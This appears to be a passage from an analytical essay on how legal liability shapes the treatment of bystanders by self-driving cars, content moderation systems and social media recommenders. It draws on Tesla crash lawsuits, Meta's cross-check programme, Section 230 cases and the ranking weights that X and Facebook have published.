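Cruise owned and operated its cars, whereas Tesla sells most of its cars to people who must supervise the software. When one of these Teslas hits a stranger, a court may have to divide the blame between the driver and the company.

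On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing nearby and had no connection with Tesla.

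McGee settled with the victims separately. Tesla went to trial and argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' lawyers answered that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, failed to make sure they were watching the road, and oversold what it could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

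If 43 million is a third of the compensation, the jury valued the victims' whole loss at about 130 million. Tesla's total bill of 243 million is almost twice that, so on these figures the exposure weight for this one accident is about 1.9, even though the jury found somebody else mainly at fault. Without the punitive damages, the weight would be 0.33.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They argued that such large punitive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court ignored a Florida law limiting punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. They asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the limit.

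If punitive damages were limited to three times Tesla's own share of the victims' loss, they would fall to about 129 million dollars, the total to 172 million and the weight to 1.3. A limit of three times the victims' whole loss would be 390 million dollars, more than the jury awarded, so it would not reduce the damages. If Tesla wins outright, the weight falls to zero.

Legislators may change the rule for later victims. A Florida senate bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in certain circumstances. It failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again. 快科技 also cites a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation of a $25,000 donation to the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee about three weeks before the brief. The donation came from a political committee linked to a lobbying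 firm that works for Tesla. The firm has many clients, and nobody has shown that the donation was connected to the case.

Since the judge's decision, Tesla has been settling other cases faster, IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In June 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian's death that involved Full Self-Driving. In September, it settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, a Tesla driver who died in 2023 when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine on a California motorway. His brother, in the passenger seat, suffered serious injuries.

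The argument in the Mendoza lawsuit fits customers better than strangers. The lawyers relied on California's consumer protection law and claimed that the name Autopilot and Elon Musk's public statements had misled Tesla's customers. The judge called the name misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead. A pedestrian did not buy a car because of Musk's statements, so she would also have to prove that they made the driver careless.

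Tesla kept the terms of the Mendoza settlement secret. Without such figures, researchers cannot compare what the company pays when a customer dies with what it pays when a non-customer dies. That comparison would be the most direct test of the claim about exposure weights.

### Who caused the crash in Katy?

The argument about the accelerator came up again in June 2026, when a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver said the car had been driving itself. A Tesla official replied that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Tesla official says driver in deadly Katy crash overrode self-driving* (2026).

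Data from the car showed that each account was partly right. The safety board found that the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving and then pressed the accelerator all the way down. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour on a residential road with a limit of 30. The findings are preliminary, but they support Tesla's position that the driver caused the crash. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family is suing him and Tesla, according to KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026).

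The family could still argue that a car that can detect the speed limit and a house in front of it should not accelerate just because the driver floors the pedal. Tesla could answer that drivers must always be able to override the software, for example to get out of the way of a truck. A court would have to decide whether a different design was reasonable and would have saved her, and the fact that the software was on does not settle that.

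The *Benavides* jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee had his foot on the accelerator, so pressing the pedal does not always clear the company. But McGee was distracted while relying on Autopilot, a kind of mistake that better monitoring might have prevented. A driver who presses the pedal to the floor gives the car a much clearer command, whether he means to or not. If Tesla had to pay for every crash in which a driver did this, its payments would partly reflect customers overriding the software and would be a poor measure of how well the software protects people outside the car.

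### Neglect or deterrence?

Waymo's record strongly suggests that self-driving cars do not ignore people outside them, but it does not show that the company gives those people full weight, because the comparison is with human drivers, who are a low standard. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians over a certain distance. A program that gives pedestrians little weight might still injure only 15, because it avoids crashes caused by drunk or distracted driving. A program that gives them full weight might slow down more near crowded pavements and injure eight. The company could truthfully advertise the first program as 85 percent safer than a human driver, even though seven of the 15 injuries could have been avoided.

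The reduction was larger for pedestrians than for cyclists or for injuries overall, but that doesn't show how the program weighs them either. A car can prevent most injuries to pedestrians by controlling its own speed and direction, but it has less control over a driver who hits it from behind and hurts its passengers. The difference could therefore appear even if the program gave everyone the same weight. To show how the program weighs each group, Waymo would have to run the same simulated scenes with different people at risk and publish how much the program delays the trip to protect each of them.

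The comparison between companies fits the theory of deterrence better. Waymo makes, owns and operates its robotaxis, so no customer is at the wheel to share the blame. Tesla's customers supervise their own cars and are usually blamed first, and Tesla has sold them software that rolls through stop signs and a driving profile called "Mad Max". Hay and Spier's model predicts a difference like this when users cannot pay for all the harm they cause. But Waymo's cars also have more kinds of sensors and drive only in areas the company has mapped, so liability explains at most part of the difference.

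The timing of Tesla's decisions is the closest thing to a test of whether liability changes how its cars drive. The *Benavides* verdict greatly raised what the company could expect to pay for killing a bystander. Two months later, Tesla released its fastest driving profile. This is weak evidence that the award had no effect, because Tesla may have finished most of the work before the verdict and may expect to win the appeal. Tesla removed rolling stops because a regulator stepped in, not because anyone won a lawsuit. The case for deterrence will be much stronger if the appeals court upholds the award and Tesla then makes its profiles slower or gives pedestrians more room, without a new regulation or a change in what buyers want.

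## Content moderation: which mistakes cost the platform

Content moderation, deciding which users' posts a platform removes, offers more chances than self-driving cars do to see how one kind of software behaves under different liability rules. In the US, a platform can owe damages for a pirated film but nothing for a user's false accusation, although it may use similar software to look for both.

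### From a score to an appeal

When someone uploads a picture, the platform's software usually compares it with digital fingerprints of pictures that reviewers have already judged illegal. If nothing matches, a classifier estimates how likely the post is to break each rule. Suppose the platform automatically removes anything that scores above 0.95 and sends anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to human reviewers. A post with a lower score stays up unless someone reports it.

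Reviewers cannot read everything in the queue, so another program decides what they see first. Facebook said in 2020 that it ranked posts by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post was spreading and how likely it was to break the rules. A false accusation against a small-town baker may reach only a few hundred people. That is enough to ruin the baker but perhaps not enough to move the post to the front of the queue, and the post stays up while it waits for review.

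If the platform removes a post, it normally tells the author, who can appeal. The baker can sometimes ask for a second review, but only if he has found the post and reported it. Appeals are therefore better at reversing wrongful removals than at getting harmful posts taken down.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board of outside experts to review some of its decisions. In 2022 the board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* reported that Meta attempts to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. Even at 99 percent accuracy, Meta would make about a million mistakes a day.

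When a platform wrongly removes a post, the author loses an audience and sometimes an income. A harmful post that stays up hurts the person it is about and may embarrass a company whose advert appears beside it. Unlike that person, the company can withdraw its adverts in response.

### When the law penalises only what stays up

The table shows what each kind of mistake can cost a platform under US law.

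| Type of post | Wrongly leaving it up | Wrongly removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated film | Copyright damages | Usually nothing, if the platform follows the rules for objections |
| Advert for prostitution | Prosecution or a lawsuit, in some circumstances | Usually nothing |
| Child-abuse image | A fine for knowingly failing to report it | Usually nothing |
| False accusation by a user | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

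Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that receives a complaint about a pirated clip can protect itself from damages by removing the clip promptly. Suppose leaving the clip up earns the platform $2, but ignoring a valid complaint would cost it $750 in damages, the usual statutory minimum. Leaving the clip up then pays only if the chance that the complaint is valid is less than 1 in 375.

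Platforms therefore have little reason to look for mistakes in these complaints, although there are many. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017) found surprisingly many complaints of doubtful validity, sent by both automated systems and people. Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)* describes a sample of 1,800 requests from the 108 million that Google Search received in six months of 2013. More than 28 percent of the sampled requests were questionable, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. Nearly 5 percent targeted something other than the work in the complaint, and another 24 percent raised other doubts, such as whether the law allowed the use without permission. At that rate, Google would have received about 30 million questionable requests in those six months.

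A questionable request is not necessarily wrong, and Google does not grant every request. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also objects that most of the requests in the study went to Google, so the figure may not hold for other companies. But the incentive to remove too much does not depend on the exact error rate.

In 2018 Congress created a similar incentive for adverts for sex. The law, known as FOSTA, made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution, and removed Section 230's protection from some claims about sex trafficking. Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, closed its US personal ads within days of the Senate vote, before the president signed the bill. The company said it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services.

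This comes close to the test Casey's thought experiment suggested, in which the law changes while demand stays the same. Craigslist's users still wanted personal ads, and the company gave legal risk as its reason for closing them. It also closed sections for people looking for a date or a friend, because it could not reliably tell those ads from the dangerous ones. The law had this effect even though prosecutors had brought only one case under the new crime by March 2021, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

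FOSTA's supporters wanted to protect trafficking victims, but sex workers lost sites they had used to find and screen clients. In a survey by Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' group, 72 percent of the 98 people who responded online reported more financial instability, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were not a random sample, and the survey cannot separate FOSTA's effects from those of the government's seizure of Backpage, the biggest site for sex work adverts, a few days before FOSTA became law. The benefit to trafficking victims is uncertain too. The Government Accountability Office found that some sites had moved abroad, where American investigators had more trouble getting evidence.

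Moderating child-abuse images carries a similar risk of over-removal. Federal law requires platforms to report the images they find, fines them for knowingly failing to, and largely protects them from lawsuits over their reports. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him and closed his account, so he lost years of emails and photographs. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the police had cleared him but that Google still refused to restore the account.

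Google would probably look for these images even without any threat of fines. The law does not require it to search, and most people who work there presumably want to stop child abuse. A company could reasonably accept many false alarms to find one abused child. But that doesn't explain why Google kept the account closed after the police had found no crime. By then the mistake was harming the father, and Google had little to lose by ignoring him.

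These over-removals mostly hurt the platform's own customers, as in the earlier example of a firm liable only for what it leaves up.

### When neither side can sue

Section 230, which bars most claims over what a platform's users post, protects a platform from liability for leaving up a false accusation and can also protect it from liability for taking down a true one. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that in October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a Canadian news site's claim against Meta for cancelling its Facebook account. The court held that Section 230 protected Meta's decision.

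A platform that faces no risk of lawsuits from either side has the same business reason to leave posts up as the immune platform in the earlier threshold example. That reason should be strongest for posts by authors who bring in the most readers and advertising money.

This immunity can apply even when victims sue over child-abuse images. *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?* (partoftheappeal) describes the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Doe v. Twitter* as holding that platforms are not liable to victims for failing to remove such images. The court allowed claims that Twitter had designed its reporting tools badly, so a victim may have a better case over those tools than over the images.

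### Cross-check

Meta's cross-check programme gave prominent users' posts more protection than other people's. Meta normally removed an ordinary user's post as soon as its systems flagged it as breaking the rules. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up until somebody reviewed it again. The reviewers could also apply exceptions that ordinary users' posts rarely received.

The lists included politicians, journalists and "business partners", which the Oversight Board understood to include celebrities and big companies likely to make money for Meta. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that the programme covered millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed.

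Meta told the Board that these decisions took more than five days on average. The Verge Today (2022) reports an average of about 12 days in the US, and one post that waited 222 days. Posts tend to get most of their views early, so a late removal may prevent little of the harm. According to The Verge Today, a cross-check backlog delayed a decision when the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape. The delay protected a man with a huge following from a mistaken removal, but it harmed the woman in the pictures.

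Meta said it would rather leave up too much of these users' content than remove too much, because of "the perception of censorship." It also wanted to avoid bad experiences for business partners and their followers. The Oversight Board concluded that the programme appeared "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to advance human rights, which Meta had claimed it did.

Extra review can also protect a war reporter whose pictures a classifier wrongly flags as propaganda. But Meta could not show the Board that cross-check made its decisions more accurate, and journalists had a less clear route onto the lists than business partners. The programme is good evidence that a company's exposure can influence moderation, though Meta wanted to avoid lost business and bad publicity, not damages.

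Meta accepted some of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations. It promised to clear the backlog and said it already removed some extremely severe posts while they awaited review. It agreed to separate business partners from people listed for human rights reasons where possible, but said business considerations would always be part of its operations. Its legal and partnerships teams decided who qualified for three of the six lists. The Board later reported that Meta had cleared the backlogs and cut a separate list of enforcement exemptions by more than half.

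Meta refused to label the accounts on the lists because it said labels would make them targets. It gave the same reason for refusing to tell people who report a post that its author gets extra review. The woman in Neymar's pictures could still report them and not learn why they stayed online.

### The January 2025 shift

In January 2025, Meta moved its rules for all users in the direction cross-check had taken for prominent ones. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme. He said he wanted to "dramatically reduce the amount of censorship" (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech. For less serious violations, it would mostly wait for users' reports instead of searching for offending posts, and would require more confidence before removing anything.

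Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch fewer bad posts in exchange for removing fewer innocent ones. Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes. It later reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic posts rose from 0.06 or 0.07 percent of Facebook views to about 0.09 percent, and bullying rose slightly. These figures understate the effect on people the old hate-speech rules protected, because posts the new rules allow no longer count as violations.

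Politics probably affected the decision. Donald Trump, who had accused Meta of censorship and threatened Zuckerberg with prison, was about to return to office. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over its suspension of his accounts in 2021. His case was weak, and a judge had dismissed his similar suit against Twitter. A powerful user can therefore make removal expensive for a platform even when he is unlikely to win in court.

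### Which countries get moderators

According to The Wall Street Journal's report on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, Facebook's employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding and labelling or removing false and misleading posts. Only 13 percent of those hours went to posts from outside the US. Outside the US, they spent almost three times as many hours on "brand safety" as on false and misleading posts. Brand safety includes keeping adverts away from posts that advertisers might object to.

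About a tenth of Facebook's daily users were in the US and Canada. By a rough estimate, the company spent 60 times as many of these moderation hours per user there as elsewhere. Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete and left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked abroad. Counting them would narrow the gap, but they did not work on hate speech or incitement, the more urgent problems in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

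In Myanmar, Facebook reached tens of millions of people, partly because it came preinstalled on phones. Reuters found that in early 2015 the company had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese. Two years later, the army began killing members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and burning their villages. UN investigators found "genocidal intent" in the operation, according to ASEAN Beat's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta* (2026).

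The investigators also called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and said its response was slow and ineffective. They did not measure how much violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent study of it. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* recounts that a report Facebook commissioned concluded the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

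### The Rohingya and Ethiopian lawsuits

Two Rohingya women sued Meta in the US on behalf of a larger group, seeking at least 150 billion dollars. A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that they had sued too late. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* that Section 230 barred the claims, because choosing which users' posts to promote is part of publishing them.

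All three judges thought their court's earlier decisions had stretched the immunity too far, but those decisions bound them. The women had also alleged that people could post on Facebook in Burmese but could report posts only in English. *Doe v. Twitter* suggests that such a claim might survive, but the women's lawyers had mentioned the problem only once in their opening brief, which the judges ruled was not enough to preserve the argument. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that Meta opposed the request.

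So far, Meta has paid legal fees and received some bad publicity over the case. Its young American users have done much better. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay US states up to 17.1 billion dollars to settle claims that its products are addictive and harm children. This fits the claim that customers have a higher exposure weight, but the two groups differ in other ways. State governments that could regulate Meta brought the children's claims, which concerned product design, whereas the Rohingya had to sue privately in a foreign court.

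The Ethiopian case has gone further. In 2021, during the Tigray war, Facebook posts identified the chemistry professor Meareg Amare as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the rebels. Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged people to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

His son Abrham Meareg, the Amnesty International legal adviser Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan institute sued Meta in Kenya. They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered there. It also argued that Facebook's terms of service required the dispute to be heard in the US, although a victim who never opened an account has not agreed to those terms. Section 230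 would probably have defeated the case in the US.

In April 2025 Kenya's High Court rejected both arguments because moderators at a centre in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook's posts when the case began. Gathimba reports that the contractor running the centre stopped this work three months later. The ruling lets victims sue, but if employing moderators in a country exposes a company to that country's courts, the company has a reason to employ them elsewhere, and those moderators may know less about the country's languages and politics.

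The Kenyan court has not yet decided whether Meta was responsible for the killing. It scheduled a hearing for November 12, 2026, on the plaintiffs' request to add new evidence, which Meta opposed.

### Language or money?

Meta could reply, with some truth, that Burmese and Amharic are harder to moderate than English. Many people in Myanmar typed with a non-standard font that Facebook's software could not read properly, and programs trained mostly on English struggle with languages that build long words from many parts. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more data alone would not solve this, because the usual methods are badly suited to such languages and to posts that mix several languages. Translation doesn't solve it either. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* found that English speakers who read translations of Mandarin posts judged the posts' harmfulness differently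 from people who read the originals.

But technical difficulty cannot explain why languages that are easy to moderate get little attention. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators with the number of posts in each language, using data that companies must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. On X, Spanish got 7 percent of English's allocation and Portuguese 9 percent, according to The Media Leader. Both languages have plenty of text for programmers to work with. YouTube gave most of the languages it covered proportionately more moderators than English, so the low numbers at X reflect the company's choice rather than a limit of the technology.

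Revenue is a better but incomplete explanation. In 2020 Facebook earned roughly half its money in the US and Canada, from about a tenth of its users. Each user there brought in about nine times as much as a user elsewhere, but the gap in hours spent on false posts was about 60 to one per user. Revenue also doesn't explain why X had about as many moderators for Bulgarian as for Italian, although it had 78 times as many posts in Italian.

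The US election and the pandemic probably account for much of the rest of Facebook's gap, because American politicians and journalists were watching how it handled false claims about both. Differences in liability for users' posts probably explain little of it, since Section 230 also protected Facebook from Americans' legal claims. Facebook did respond when Germany threatened penalties. It opened a second moderation centre there in 2017, when the NetzDG law was about to introduce large fines for platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts.

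Low investment in moderation can also hurt the people who write posts. Platforms that moderate a language badly both miss harmful posts and remove harmless ones, so people in poorer countries may be harmed whether the threshold for removal is raised or lowered. Reviewers who understand their language and software that works well in it would help them more than a change in the threshold.

Facebook's record in Myanmar shows how quickly a company can improve its moderation when it decides to. At the end of 2017, Facebook's own systems found 13 percent of the posts it acted against there for hate speech, and users reported the rest. By the third quarter of 2018, the systems found 63 percent, and by the end of the year Facebook had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. These percentages don't measure how much hate speech Facebook still missed. The language was as difficult to moderate as before,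 and no court had ordered Facebook to pay anyone. The company was under pressure from the UN, the press and the US Congress, but more than 700,000 Rohingya had fled the country by the time that pressure took effect.

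## Recommender systems: objectives built from users' reactions

A post that a platform leaves up can reach ten people or ten million, depending largely on the recommender system, the program that chooses what each user sees and in what order. Social media recommenders mostly rank posts by the user's predicted reactions. The people a post is about affect its ranking only if they affect those predictions.

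### How X scores a post

When someone opens X, the platform first narrows about a billion posts down to a few thousand. It does this mainly from users' own behaviour, such as follows, likes, mutes and blocks, according to Twitter's *RETREIVAL SIGNALS*. A model then predicts how likely this viewer is to react to each post in various ways. Each reaction $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which the system multiplies by the predicted probability $p_k$. The post's score is the sum:

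$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Posts with higher scores generally appear higher in the feed. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published its weights. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, called this the first time a major social media platform had released its engagement formula. The weights were not in the main code, because the company changes them often and stores them separately.

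Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on X and the riots of 2024, lists the weights. The table uses them to score two invented posts, a photo of a flower show and a false accusation that a baker, who has no account, stole from the till. The probabilities are also invented, and the table leaves out clicks and video views.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Accusation: chance | Accusation: points |
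|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 8% | 1.080 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 1% | 0.750 |
| Negative feedback, such as a block or "show less" | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 | 0.1% | −0.369 |
| Score | | | 0.219 | | 1.146 |

The accusation scores five times as high as the photo because people will argue about it, even though viewers are much less likely to like it and ten times as likely to report it. The photo would score higher only if the chance of a viewer reporting the accusation rose from 0.1 percent to about 0.35 percent.

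Every number in the table applies to something the viewer might do. The baker could lose his job and his customers without changing the score. The penalties for reports and negative feedback help him only when a viewer objects on his behalf, which a viewer who believes the accusation has no reason to do.

The score also differs for each viewer. If the model predicts that the baker's sister would report the post, the post ranks lower in her feed but not in the feeds of people who dislike him. The people most likely to defend him are therefore among the least likely to see it.

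### The 2026 code

For a while, outsiders could read X's code but not its current weights. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the version X had updated in 2025, which contained 30 weights, all set to a default of zero, with the real values stored elsewhere. In January 2026, X published a rewritten system that uses a model based on its Grok chatbot to predict 15 reactions, from likes to reports (X, 2026). X's description gives the same weighted sum but no weights.

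X released the weights in August 2026, along with much more of its code, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table compares the 2023 weights with those that Social Media Today reported from the new release.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
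| "Not interested" | −74 | −43 |
| Mute | −74 | −59 |
| Block | −74 | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 one weight covered all negative feedback short of a report, so to apply the new weights to the same invented probabilities, we treat all of that feedback as "not interested". We also leave out the author's response. The photo then scores 0.104 and the accusation 0.006. The lower weight on replies has reversed their order. But a 1 percent chance that the viewer copies the accusation's link to send to someone would add 0.20 and put the accusation back in front. The new weights may be better or worse for the baker, depending on whether people argue about him on X or share the story elsewhere.

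*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer and that the formula never counts the reports a post has received. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is therefore wrong. Reports could still affect the post through moderation or later training.

X changed its ranking because of angry replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, as reported in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). In July the company had given the predictor what he called a 15x boost for friends' posts. The blogger reads the code as adding 15 to the usual weight of 5, which would make the weight four times as large. Bier said ragebait had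 fallen by an order of magnitude, though Engadget's reporter had not noticed this in their own feed. The change could make X much more pleasant for its users, but the ranking still rewards posts that are predicted to get replies, which can include a friend's false rumour.

People who do not use X get some protection from a filter that runs after ranking and removes posts for reasons such as spam, violence and gore. The filter is stricter with posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, so a post can be removed from a stranger's feed and still reach the author's followers. This is a reasonable way to respect what users have asked to see, but it gives less protection to someone whose attackers all follow the same account.

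### Facebook's experiments

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", by which it meant exchanges between people rather than passive reading and watching. The Wall Street Journal later published Facebook's internal point system from documents that Frances Haugen had disclosed. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30.

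Facebook presented the change as good for users' well-being. The documents also show that staff were worried because people had been commenting and posting less during 2017. Political parties adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party told Facebook that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative because of the change. Any effect this had on a country's politics also reached voters who never used Facebook.

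Some fixes did not reduce use of the platform. In 2017 Facebook began counting the angry emoji as five likes. It cut the weight to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero in September of that year. According to The Washington Post, users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and used Facebook just as much as before.

Facebook also tried making more use of dislikes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes an internal test in which a model predicted dislikes partly from small actions such as clicking the X in a post's corner. Using these predictions in the ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 percent, and more users said the content they saw was worth their time. But people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones, so there was little data to train the model.

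Another experiment came closer to taking outsiders into account. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be judged bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts it predicted users would call bad. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the first version made objectionable posts less visible but that people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits did not fall, and Facebook adopted it.

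The survey still relied on users, and a user who believes that refugees are criminals may call a post attacking them good for the world. But Facebook was asking users about effects on other people, which predictions of likes and replies do not measure. The company had therefore built a rough measure of harm to outsiders and knew how to use it, but it chose the setting that did not reduce visits.

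### Evidence that feeds harm outsiders

The best-known evidence of physical harm comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) examined 3,335 attacks on refugees over about two years from January 2015. They measured anti-refugee feeling each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in towns with higher Facebook use than in otherwise similar towns with lower use.

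Towns with many Facebook users might differ in some other way that makes them more violent when refugees are in the news. To check for this, Müller and Schwarz looked at local internet failures and Facebook outages. The link between AfD posts about refugees and attacks disappeared during both, and AfD posts about other subjects showed no such link. The New York Times, citing a 2018 draft, reported that attacks were about 50 percent more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average.

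That figure is somewhat uncertain because Facebook doesn't publish how many people use it in each town, so one of the study's measures estimated Facebook use from followers of Nutella's German page. The outages are stronger evidence, but they cut people off from the whole platform, including private messages and groups, so they can't show how many attacks would have happened if Facebook had listed posts in chronological order.

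Amnesty International tried to connect riots to a specific ranking formula. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, and people on X falsely claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. Within a day, posts with similar speculation had an estimated 27 million impressions. Rioters attacked a mosque and tried to burn buildings that housed asylum seekers.

Amnesty International analysed 292 posts and reposts by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson from six days of the unrest. About 15 percent had more than a million views each, although he had only around 900,000 followers. A woman with fewer than 9,000 followers called for people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers, and her post had 310,000 views. Amnesty International concludes that X's ranking helped spread such posts, but concedes that a public crisis and users' own sharing would also increase views. Without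 a comparison feed, we cannot separate these causes. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, concluded that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the disorder, but that finding is about the posts rather than the ranking.

Experiments on feeds can isolate the effect of ranking, but they measure users' attitudes rather than attacks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the posts Twitter's ranking selected for users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 46 percent in the ranked feed expressed hostility towards the other side, versus 38 percent in the chronological feed. Users also said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their opponents.

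*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in their feeds for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Users who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The effect was small, but the experiment was short. Most people who feel slightly colder towards their opponents will never attack anyone, so the experiment supports only one step in the argument that ranking leads to violence.

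A platform can also harm people who don't use it, simply because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students that offered real money for deactivating accounts for four weeks. The average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while other students stayed, but was willing to pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok and $10 for Instagram. Students without accounts would also pay to have the others leave.

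The second offer shows that part of the 59 dollars a month at which users valued TikTok in the first offer comes from not being the only person left out. Being left out is a much milder harm than an assault, and it falls on potential customers rather than permanent outsiders. It is also good for business, since people who feel excluded have a reason to join.

### Lawsuits by users and by outsiders

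Young users have begun to win in court. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who said she had been addicted to their apps since childhood and that the apps had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the blame to Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, and Meta and YouTube said they would appeal. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties in a child safety case. Meta's later settlement with US states also concerned harm to young users.

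Non-customers who sue platforms over harms linked to recommendations have mostly lost. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, arguing that the companies had aided terrorism by letting the group use their platforms and by recommending its posts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that the companies had offered the same service to everyone and had not knowingly helped with the attack. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, decided the same day, the court declined to rule on whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

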